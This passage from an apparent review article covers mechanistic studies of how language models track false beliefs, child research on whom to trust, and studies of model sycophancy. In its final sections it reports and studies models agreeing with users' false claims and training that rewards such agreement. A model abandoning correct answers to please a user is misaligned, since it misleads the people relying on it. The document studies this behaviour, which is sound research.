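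2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla (second character), the cup (second container) and the coffee (second drink) together. It does the same at "beer" with the marks for Bob, the jar and the beer.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these copies with the marks stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
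4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word itself and copies "coffee" into the answer.

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the model places one copy of a mark beside information it might need, because the question comes after the story, and later uses a matching copy to retrieve that information.

The best evidence for this account is a wrong answer that it predicts. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of this story's prompt to the same place in the original. When they did this late in the network, after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original, as tea is in the second. At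 these layers, the researchers had moved the instruction to fetch the first drink.

Some stories also specify whether one character can see the other. If Bob can watch Carla, he knows about the coffee. In these stories, the model uses another lookback to link the sentence about who can see whom to the later question. Replacing the activations of that sentence alone could change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" only up to about layer 23. Replacing those of the question alone worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, changing the answer required replacing both, as one would expect if each held half of the information the lookback needs. What this lookback retrieves isn't settled, because a story with two characters leaves several possibilities open.

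Nobody in these stories has a false belief like Maxi's, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Much of the same mechanism would also help a model answer an ordinary question about who filled what. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story.

### When someone simply states a belief

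A user who says that Australia's capital is Sydney has stated a belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what the user has seen. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* compares stated beliefs with inferred ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which event a character had seen reversed an inferred belief 99% of the time. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character had seen made no difference.

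The model nevertheless stores both kinds of belief in much the same place. Suppose a prompt states that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. A small part of the model's activations, which the paper calls a value slot, holds a color, and replacing its contents changes the answer. The slot works the same way for the believed color and the real one. A different part at the end of the question, which the paper calls a router, determines which of the two colors the model reports. Removing the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the router for reality lowered its accuracy on the real color from 100% to 2%.

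Cosmides and Tooby argued that a mind has to label a stored claim as somebody's belief. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe can detect such a label at the color word with perfect accuracy, but the slot at that word that controls the answer doesn't distinguish belief from reality. The model selects between them when it processes the question.

This mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, located the router in three models of about three billion parameters. Their prompts described a cup that has one color in reality and another in a painting, in the past, in a hypothetical or in someone's belief. An intervention trained on one of these contexts changed the answer in the others 79% to 92% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% for a random intervention of the same size. Beliefs were no more separate from the other contexts than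 those contexts were from each other.

### A belief, a photograph and a line of Python

A photograph of a food truck goes out of date when the truck moves, just as a person's belief does. The correct answer to a question about either is the old location, not the current one. Questions about the photograph therefore test the same logic without requiring an understanding of another person. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced this comparison for testing children in 1990.

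In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added a version in Python code.

| | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move it |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it after the move |
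| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list, so `b` keeps the old item. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

If a model used the same mechanism in all three tasks, that would suggest the mechanism is not specific to stories or minds. Memorizing how stories about people leaving rooms tend to end would help little with the code, and a mechanism only for minds should not be active for the photograph or the code.

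### Swapping one head at a time

Sahin and colleagues tested what each attention head contributes by recording its output at the end of one prompt and inserting it at the same point in another. They scored each head by how far this swap moved the model toward the answer they expected if the head carried the relevant information. For example, if the model favored Elm Avenue by 5 logits before the swap and by 2 after it, the head scored 3.

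The pairs of prompts distinguish heads that carry the answer from heads that carry whether Alice's belief is out of date. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one prompt, and watch it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. She will look on Elm Avenue in both, so copying a head's output from the first prompt into the second will have no effect if the head carries only the answer. If the head carries "Alice's belief is out of date", the copied output should push the second answer toward Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be. Other pairs keep Alice's belief out of date but swap the two streets, which identifies the heads that carry the answer.

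The heads that signal divergence, meaning that a belief no longer matches the world, are mostly different from the heads that retrieve the answer. The divergence heads are concentrated in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, and the retrieval heads are mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both the answer and the state of Alice's belief changed, the sum of each head's two separate scores predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The same arrangement appeared in Gemma-2-27B-it.

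Mostly the same heads signaled divergence in all three tasks. Across the model's 1,920 heads, the correlation between scores was 0.90 for belief and Python code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for belief and photographs. Most heads had almost no effect, so these correlations depend mainly on a few dozen strong ones. Still, it is striking that belief scores correlated more strongly with code scores than with photograph scores.

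### Using a photograph to change a belief

The same head could matter in two tasks but do something different in each. Sahin and colleagues therefore calculated how the average outputs of 22 divergence heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the answers 23.2 logits toward the other location, relative to a random change of the same size. The equivalent difference from the belief stories moved them 20.9 logits.

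The table shows how well this worked between tasks, as a percentage of the effect that each task's own direction produced.

| Direction taken from | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Each transfer reused only the direction from another task, because the researchers set the size of the push using the task they were testing. They also chose the heads for their effect on beliefs, which may be partly why transfer to belief questions worked best. The weaker results on other tasks suggest that the tasks share a component but that each also has something specific to it.

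The divergence signal seems to affect the answer partly by directing the attention heads that retrieve it. When the researchers added the signal for a false belief to stories in which Alice had seen the move, those heads attended more to the old location, and accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. A random change of the same size lowered accuracy only to 86%. Removing the signal from false-belief stories also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about the same as with a random change. The model must therefore have other ways of finding the old location.

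Because the old location always comes first in the stories, a head might only be signaling "use the location mentioned first". In the code prompts, the researchers could vary position separately. The divergence heads' outputs depended much more on whether `b` was a copy than on the requested item's position, and swapping these outputs still changed the answer when the correct answer was in the same position in both prompts.

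If one item in the original list changes, a copy still matches it on all the others. In a further test, the heads' outputs reflected whether the list was a separate copy, even when the question was about an item on which both lists agreed, but they didn't reliably reflect whether that item differed. In the code task, then, the signal is closer to marking a separate record than to marking a wrong value.

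### The comparison with the human brain

Sahin and colleagues contrast their results with brain-imaging studies. In people, reasoning about mental states consistently involves the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction. The latter responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs with the same content. The usual interpretation is that humans have a system specialized for thinking about minds, although Sahin and colleagues also cite work that questions this view.

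Activity patterns in the right temporoparietal junction also reflect what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. The model's divergence heads, by contrast, register whether a representation is out of date and carry little information about its content.

A brain scan shows that a region is more active for beliefs than for photographs, whereas swapping an attention head's output tests whether that output affects the model's answer. People could also use some general machinery for both beliefs and photographs, even if the region is more active for beliefs.

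### From Alice's belief to a user's claim

A model can pass a false-belief task without a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. It can say where Alice will look for the truck if it can keep an old value separate from a new one and retrieve the one the question requires.

Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have processes specific to beliefs. They swapped outputs only at the end of the prompt, and by then the model may already have computed that Alice missed the move. That step depends on what she could see, while for a photograph it depends only on when someone took it. Prakash and colleagues' visibility lookback begins earlier, at the sentence about who can see whom, so the processing of beliefs and photographs could differ there. Sahin and colleagues also tested only two instruction-tuned models on simple stories, and their results don't show at what model size or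 stage of training the divergence heads appear.

It also doesn't show that these heads act when a user makes a false claim. Alice's story gives both the old location and the new one, but a user who insists that Australia's capital is Sydney gives only the false answer, so the model has to recall Canberra from its training. The question is also about Australia, not what the user believes. And if the heads mainly register that something is a separate record, they might respond to a user's claim the same way whether it is true or false.

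Other researchers have looked for the heads involved in sycophancy. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads that signal that a statement is wrong, both when a model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed factual accuracy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies a few early heads that carry the user's opinion before the model retrieves its answer. By contrast, silencing these heads reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues report that the components behind deference to users also help models update on information in general, so sycophancy may rely on general-purpose components too.

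Any of these heads might overlap with Sahin's, but nobody appears to have published a direct test. Researchers could identify the divergence heads using stories like Alice's, then silence them while a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If this changed how often the model agreed with the user, and silencing other heads in the same layers did not, that would connect tracking a character's belief with resisting a user's.

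## How children decide whom to believe

A model that correctly represents a user's belief still has to decide whether to adopt it. Alice's belief about the truck is only useful for predicting where Alice will look, but a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney offers the claim as information. Children learn much of what they know from what other people tell them. They can't check for themselves that germs exist or that the Earth is round, and the people who tell them are sometimes wrong.

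### A brush, a plate and a toma

Psychologists use the term "selective trust" for a child's preference for learning from some people over others. In *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004), three- and four-year-olds met two people, one who named objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. Both then gave names for objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which person had been reliable or unreliable preferred the reliable person's names for the new objects.

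*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) used short films for the same purpose. A man puts a brush on a table between two women in different-colored shirts. One woman says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. After four familiar objects, he puts down an unfamiliar one, such as a rubber squeegee, and the experimenter asks the child which woman to ask for its name. One woman then calls it a "toma" and the other a "gobi", and the experimenter asks the child which name is right. A child who ignores which woman was right earlier will pick the accurate one half the time.

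The test only works if children know the familiar words, because otherwise they can't tell who made the mistakes. In the first experiment, every child chose "brush" over "plate", and one child in the whole experiment sided with a speaker who was wrong when the other was right. (That child thought a bowl was a clock.)

An earlier study by Koenig and Harris suggested that the age of four was a turning point. As Pasquini and colleagues recount, four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one, but three-year-olds chose at random. Both ages preferred the accurate speaker to one who admitted not knowing the objects' names. Koenig and Harris thought the difference might lie in children's understanding of false belief. Children understand that someone can fail to know something before they understand that someone can be mistaken, so three-year-olds may not know what to make of a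 person who calls a brush a plate.

Pasquini and colleagues then made the speakers easier to tell apart. The women kept the same seats, the experimenter referred to them by shirt color, and each woman named four familiar objects instead of three. Three-year-olds now preferred the accurate speaker too, so they had probably struggled earlier partly because they lost track of who had said what.

### How strong the preference is

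*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies containing 88 experiments with children aged three to six. In one of its three meta-analyses, children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable speaker, which was stronger at four than at three. In another, they showed a preference of similar size for speakers with attractive social traits, such as being nice.

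The third looked at experiments in which one speaker knew more but had the less appealing traits. Three-year-olds showed no preference for the more knowledgeable speaker, while children from four to six consistently favored that speaker.

An earlier review, Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, reports effect sizes for experiments on past accuracy as d, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

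| Median effect (d) | Choosing whom to ask | Choosing whose answer to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Age three | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Age four | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Speakers also differ socially | −0.03 | −0.17 |

The last row shows how easily other information about the speakers can cancel children's preference for accuracy. The figures are averages, and even without such a conflict, children often choose the inaccurate speaker. A four-year-old who trusts the accurate speaker four times out of five is doing well.

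### One mistake or several

Real people are rarely right or wrong every time, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman was right. The table shows how often children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave a new object.

| Familiar objects named correctly by each woman | Age three | Age four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
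| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds did better than chance only when one woman had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that children this age trust everyone at first and stop trusting a person after a single error. If so, when one woman was right 75% of the time and the other was never right, they would trust neither, because both had made errors. Some children did object that neither woman was very good at answering.

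Four-year-olds could be keeping a count in which each speaker starts at 0 and loses a point for each error. The woman who was right three times out of four ends at −1 and the one who was always wrong ends at −4, so the child trusts the first. When the second woman was instead right once out of four times, the scores are −1 and −3. This difference is smaller, and four-year-olds were less selective between these two women. They didn't distinguish between them at all when choosing whom to ask.

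Children might also be tracking the proportion of a speaker's errors rather than the number. Pasquini and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two strategies, with one speaker who is right four times out of eight and another who is wrong four times out of four. Both make four errors, so a child who counts errors would trust them equally, while a child who tracks proportions would prefer the first speaker.

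The account doesn't explain every result. When one woman had answered correctly 75% of the time and the other 25%, three-year-olds could say which had been better at answering, but they then accepted names for objects from both women equally often. Pasquini and colleagues say they can't explain this.

Judging other people's accuracy also seems to be partly separate from judging one's own. Baer, Malik and Odic (2021), in *Are children’s judgments of another’s accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, asked children aged four to seven which of two characters had done better in a shape-drawing contest. The same children also picked which of two questions about the sizes of shapes they felt surer of answering. Performance on the two tasks should correlate if both depend on how precisely a child perceives size, but four experiments found no consistent correlation. When someone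 contradicts a listener, the listener needs both judgments to weigh the speaker's reliability against their own.

### Accurate but hesitant

A speaker's past accuracy can also conflict with how sure the speaker sounds. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds films of two women talking about animals. For half of the children, the films began with familiar animals. One woman shrugged and guessed that whales live in the water, while the other confidently said that they live in the ground. The women then disagreed about unfamiliar animals, such as whether a fish was a lanternfish or a paddlefish, with the first woman still hesitant and the second still confident.

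Children who had seen only the unfamiliar animals sided with the confident woman 59% of the time. Those who knew her record did so 40% of the time overall. The younger half of this group, up to about five years and one month, chose at random, while the older half sided with her only 32% of the time.

Forgetting doesn't explain the younger children's choices. Most of the children could say afterwards who had been right about the familiar animals, and excluding those who couldn't didn't remove the effect of age. The experiment doesn't show whether the younger children didn't know that a good record is better evidence than a confident manner, or knew it but found the confident manner hard to ignore.

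Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One sounded sure both times, and the other sounded sure only when she was right. Adults later believed the second witness, who seemed to know when she might be wrong. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who always sounded sure, and so did adults who were distracted by another task.

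### Trusting people while watching them

The theory of epistemic vigilance, the checking of source and content described at the start, tries to explain why people have such abilities. Sperber and colleagues argue that the main danger in listening to others is deception. A listener wants the truth, but a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and a false statement sometimes does that better than a true one. Incompetence is a lesser danger, because other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things we don't. If listeners had no defense against deception, listening could stop being worthwhile.

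Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. Vigilance in this sense rules out only blind trust, so people can be vigilant and still trust each other.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued instead that people first accept whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and a reason. In one experiment, participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true.

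Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. People may therefore check whether to trust a message at the same time as they work out what it would mean if it were true.

The theory fits some conversations better than others. A user who says Sydney is Australia's capital is probably mistaken rather than lying, so the listener needs to judge competence more than honesty. Most experiments on naming objects also concern competence, although children might think a woman who calls a brush a plate is joking or lying.

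### Kindness, falsehood and deceit

Mascaro and Sperber examined honesty directly in three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. In the second, children were told that the speaker was a liar, but they did not understand until age four that what the liar said was false. In the third, children were told only that the speaker intended to deceive them, and had to infer that the speaker was lying. They could do this from around age four, and kept improving over the next two years.

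Mascaro and Sperber conclude that children's vigilance against deception has three separate parts. A child can prefer a kind speaker without thinking about truth. To reject a liar's statement, the child has to treat it as false. To see through a deceiver, the child also has to work out what someone who intends to deceive would say.

Three-year-olds can be very trusting when there is only one speaker. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which a sticker is under one of two bowls and an adult, whom the experimenter calls "tricky", always points to the empty one. The adult keeps the sticker if the child chooses wrongly. After ten rounds, the youngest children still hadn't learned to pick the other bowl. Three-year-olds also keep trusting people who are merely mistaken about where something is.

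This seems to contradict the experiments with two speakers, in which children of the same age avoid the inaccurate one. Mascaro and Morin point out that the tasks differ. A child who hears two speakers can go with the more accurate one, but a child who hears only one has to decide that the message is false and infer that the opposite is true. The Sydney exchange has only one speaker, so success at choosing between two speakers is limited evidence of how a listener would handle it.

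Three-year-olds understand that statements can be false. In *Right and righteous* (2013), a study of 104 children aged two to five, even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones, though only older children could sort them into "truth" and "lie". Mascaro and Morin therefore think three-year-olds have most of the abilities they need but don't expect to need them, because they assume people tell the truth. *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children’s difficulties* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2017) uses the same trusting attitude to explain why preschoolers are bad at hiding and lying. For example, three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek often announce where they will hide.

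Saying that children trust people because they are trusting risks merely redescribing the behavior. Mascaro and Morin's best evidence is that three-year-olds who had practiced misleading an opponent by turning an arrow could later do it by pointing, which they normally find hard. They could already point to the wrong place but hadn't thought of doing so. Children might also fail because they can't hold back a habit of believing people, but that is a separate question, which comes up again with children who give in despite knowing better.

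### Does selective trust require an understanding of false belief?

The turning points in these studies fall at about the age when children start to pass false-belief tasks, so one ability may depend on the other. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with a version of the sweet-box task. They used a crayon box that held birthday candles and asked about the child's own belief, a friend's and a toy bunny's. Children's scores on the task didn't predict selective trust once the researchers controlled for age.

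Eighteen children got every one of these questions wrong. When one woman had always been right and the other always wrong, these children still scored 7.0 out of 10 on the trust questions, where guessing would give 5. They scored 6.9 when the second woman had instead been right a quarter of the time.

*Theory of mind selectively predicts preschoolers' knowledge-based selective word learning* (Brosseau-Liard, Penney and Poulin-Dubois, 2015) did find a connection between children's word learning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know and believe. In the study, 65 children, mostly around four years old, completed four theory-of-mind tasks. They also chose between the puppets in each of two pairs. In the first pair, only one puppet had named familiar objects correctly. In the second, only one could lift heavy-looking boxes, which doesn't indicate how many words either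 puppet knows.

Children with better theory of mind were more likely to learn words from the accurate puppet, but no more likely to learn them from the strong one. We would expect this if they saw accuracy as a sign of knowledge. If they were just more attentive to differences between people, they should have relied more on strength too.

But the strength comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The children as a group didn't prefer the strong puppet, so there was little selective learning in that choice for theory of mind to predict. The study also analyzed the two choices separately and didn't test whether the difference between the two results was reliable.

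The connection with accuracy was also small. Age and theory of mind together explained about 11% of the variation between children. When Brosseau-Liard and colleagues looked at the four tasks one at a time, the "diverse beliefs" task predicted selective trust, but the other three, including the false-belief task, didn't. In the diverse beliefs task, a child guesses whether a cat is in the bushes or the garage, hears that Linda thinks it's in the other place, and says where Linda will look. Nobody reveals where the cat is, so the child has to understand that Linda's belief differs from their own but doesn't have to judge whether that belief is false. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

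Later studies gave mixed results. Dutemple, Hakimi and Poulin-Dubois (2023), in *Do I know what they know?*, tried to replicate the connection with preschoolers and found none in their first experiment. Their second experiment found a connection between selective learning and reasoning about beliefs, which held when they combined both samples. *Savvy or haphazard?* tested 176 children aged three to six in a series of studies and found that theory of mind predicted none of their skills at choosing whom to learn from. Those skills were also mostly unrelated to one another. For example, a child who favored accurate speakers wasn't especially likely to favor confident ones, or ones who had seen the object in question.

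### Why the correlation can't settle it

If selective trust required an understanding of false belief, no child without that understanding would trust selectively. A correlation between the two abilities can't establish that requirement, because a third factor, such as better language, could make children good at both. Choosing carefully whom to believe might even help children learn about minds.

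Pasquini's 18 children are more informative, since they did well at one task and failed the other completely. They still don't disprove the requirement, because some of them may have understood more than their answers to the crayon-box questions showed. Pasquini and colleagues warn that the questions were hard, and even the four-year-olds got only 53% right, no better than guessing.

The failures to find a connection aren't conclusive either, because a child who answers only three or four questions gets a noisy score. Noise in two tests shrinks the correlation between them:

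observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, invented values that are not unusually low for short tests. The observed correlation would be about 0.24, and researchers would need around 130 children for an 80% chance of detecting it. Studies of 40 or 65 children would often miss it. Low reliability may also partly explain why the tasks in *Savvy or haphazard?* were only weakly related.

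Children can probably be selective about whom they believe without passing a false-belief task, though understanding beliefs seems to help somewhat. It surely helps when the subject is belief itself. In *Preschoolers’ theory of mind knowledge influences whom they trust* (2015), children who did better on false-belief tasks were more likely to side with an adult who understood false belief over one who didn't. A child who fails the task can't tell which of those adults is right, just as a child who didn't know the word "brush" couldn't tell which woman had made a mistake.

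### A simpler explanation, and where it stops

A child could pass the standard experiment by keeping track of who has been right, without understanding why. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) describes and tests an even simpler process, proposed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. In this process, one speaker says "ball" while the child is looking at a ball, and the other says "dog". Because the first speaker's word matches what the child sees, the child starts to pay more attention to that speaker, and so learns more of the new words that speaker uses.

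Schütte and colleagues reversed the usual order by presenting the claims first. Forty-two five-year-olds saw two women each claim that a different strange object was the "Mido", and found out only afterwards that one of the women named familiar objects wrongly. The children couldn't have paid more attention to the other woman's claim because she was reliable, since they didn't yet know that she was. Still, 69% of them chose her object, and just over half of those explained their choice by saying that she had been right about other things. Five-year-olds can therefore use a speaker's record to reconsider what they have already heard. Three-year-olds might still rely on paying more attention to reliable speakers.

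In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* (Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), four- and five-year-olds saw two puppets that were always right, so they could not use past accuracy to choose between them. One puppet said there was a hippo under a cup and then lifted the cup. The other lifted the cup before saying the same thing. When asked which puppet knew what was under another cup, 75% of the children picked the one that had spoken before looking. They seem to have worked out what that puppet must have known, which requires an understanding of knowledge and ignorance but not of false belief.

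Children of this age don't always reason so carefully. As Aboody and colleagues note, preschoolers can fail to make allowances for someone who misnamed an object while blindfolded. They probably rely on a speaker's past accuracy when that is enough, and reason about what the speaker knows when the situation makes that easy.

Children also can't rely on a speaker's record when a stranger talks about an unfamiliar subject. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, gave children aged four to eleven a choice between a puppet that said "a dibleur is a dibleur", which has to be true, and one that said "a dibleur is a bird", which might be false. Even four-year-olds preferred the second puppet. When its claims were obviously wrong, children switched to the first. So children trust an informative speaker before they have proof that the speaker is accurate.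 This is a sensible way to learn, but it can lead them to believe a confident, detailed mistake.

### From children to models

Some of these findings should hold for any learner, because a learner has to learn some facts before it can judge a speaker by them. A child who hasn't learned the word "brush" can't count the error against a speaker who calls a brush a "plate", and a model that hasn't learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't count the error against a user who says it is Sydney.

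Other findings about children may not hold for models but are worth testing. Children prefer accurate speakers before they can reliably reject what a single misleading speaker tells them, so a model might also favor the more accurate of two sources but give in to one insistent user. A tester who tries only one of these situations could badly misjudge the model. And if children can trust selectively while failing false-belief tasks, a model that does poorly on those tasks might still give a reliable source more weight than an unreliable one.

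Children's ages don't correspond to model sizes, because a model with one billion parameters never grows into one with seven billion the way a three-year-old grows into a four-year-old. Checkpoints from one model's training are a closer comparison, but still a poor one. From the start, the model trains on adults' writing about liars, experts and mistakes, so it could learn abilities in a different order from children. Matching scores can also mislead, since GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on Kosinski's false-belief tasks but its successor failed on harder stories.

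Researchers could run a test on models that they can't run on children. They could again remove OLMo-2-7B's router for belief, then give the altered model two speakers, one of whom has been wrong about familiar facts, and see whose answer it accepts on something new. If both the original and altered models favored the accurate speaker, that preference wouldn't depend on the removed mechanism.

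## How models weigh a speaker's word as evidence

A child who accepts the word "toma" from a woman who has named everything else correctly is learning from her. A model that accepts a user's claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney may also be treating the claim as information, but giving it too much weight. It may instead be agreeing to please the user.

### The case for flattery

The older explanation is that training can reward agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people like replies that agree with them, the reward model will learn to favour agreement, even with a false claim.

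The best evidence comes from existing preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed such data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with such a preference. In an idealised version of RLHF,

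probability of a reply after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pursues reward. Suppose a base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. A base model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7%, because the reward adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting point. So a wide truth margin protects an answer in training much as it does in conversation.

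By the same formula, if the reward model scores corrections higher, training makes the model agree less. This may be why later training raised yielding in some of Huang and Cai's lineages and lowered it in others. In the experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the reward gap predicted which way behaviour changed. This account covers where the tendency to agree comes from, but not what a trained model responds to when a user makes a claim.

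### The same claim from somebody else

If a model agrees with false claims to please the user, it should agree much less often when the claim comes from somebody else. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) in their study of in-context updating (revising an answer in light of new information in the prompt). They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer, attributed to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool.

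Every kind of source changed some answers, and credible sources changed far more than the user did. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the professor's. Flattery would have led them to choose the user's answer instead. The user had somewhat more influence than an unnamed third party, so models may still give a claim some extra weight because it comes from the user.

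The researchers also told the models how often a source had been right before: 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as this figure rose, as they should. Suppose a question has ten options and a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the source's answer against any one rival should then be multiplied by 81 for the 90% source, 9 for the 50% source and 2.25 for the 20% source. A model that favours its own answer over the source's by 20 to 1 should therefore switch only for the 90% source. Shapira and colleagues claim only that models shift more for sources that appear more reliable, not that they shift by the right amount.

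A lookup tool's result was among the most persuasive sources, but a user's report that the tool had returned the same answer swayed most models nearly as much. A user could therefore get much of the same effect by making up a tool result.

### When the user can't see the answer

The user who makes a claim is also the audience for the answer. To test whether that matters, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information, so the models hadn't simply ignored the instructions.

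This is good evidence against the idea that the models tailor their answers to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training taught them to agree, because a model rewarded for agreement could keep agreeing even when no one is watching. The models were also told in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score. The experiment therefore varied whether the user could see the answer, but the user's approval did not count toward the score in either condition.

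Another result in the same study fits flattery better. Users told two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that they wanted a particular answer, in sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". Wanting an answer to be true is no evidence that it is. Llama abandoned 57.7% of its correct answers and Qwen 73.6%, compared with 57.4% and 51.3% when users expressed ordinary beliefs or doubts. Some of this may be an effect of seeing a letter in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues found even when nobody endorsed the letter. Either way, the models weren't weighing evidence in a way that would justify changing their answers.

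### Shared weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights (parameters) that support deference in those two smaller models. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce sycophantic replies and disturb ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 most promising weights out of billions. On new questions, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Most general abilities stayed close to their original level. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect.

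None of the examples used to choose the weights involved a reliable source or a correct suggestion. The table shows how far each kind of claim moved the log-odds toward the asserted answer, before and after the change.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
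| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Everything in the table fell, including the useful corrections in the last row. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights selected in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, and a search based on factual recall gave about 1%. Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources therefore rely on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

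Shapira and colleagues infer from this that making a model less sycophantic risks making it less likely to learn from anyone. Likewise, the more that prompts and other interventions against sycophancy reduced agreement with users, the more they reduced agreement with credible sources, with correlations of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

The change can weaken false claims and reliable corrections by different amounts. In Llama, it reduced the influence of a user's false claims by 35% and that of a reliable source's corrections by 53%, which is a poor trade-off. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. The change did little to reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive validation of a user's feelings, so the result applies only to factual claims.

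### Measuring how much is too much

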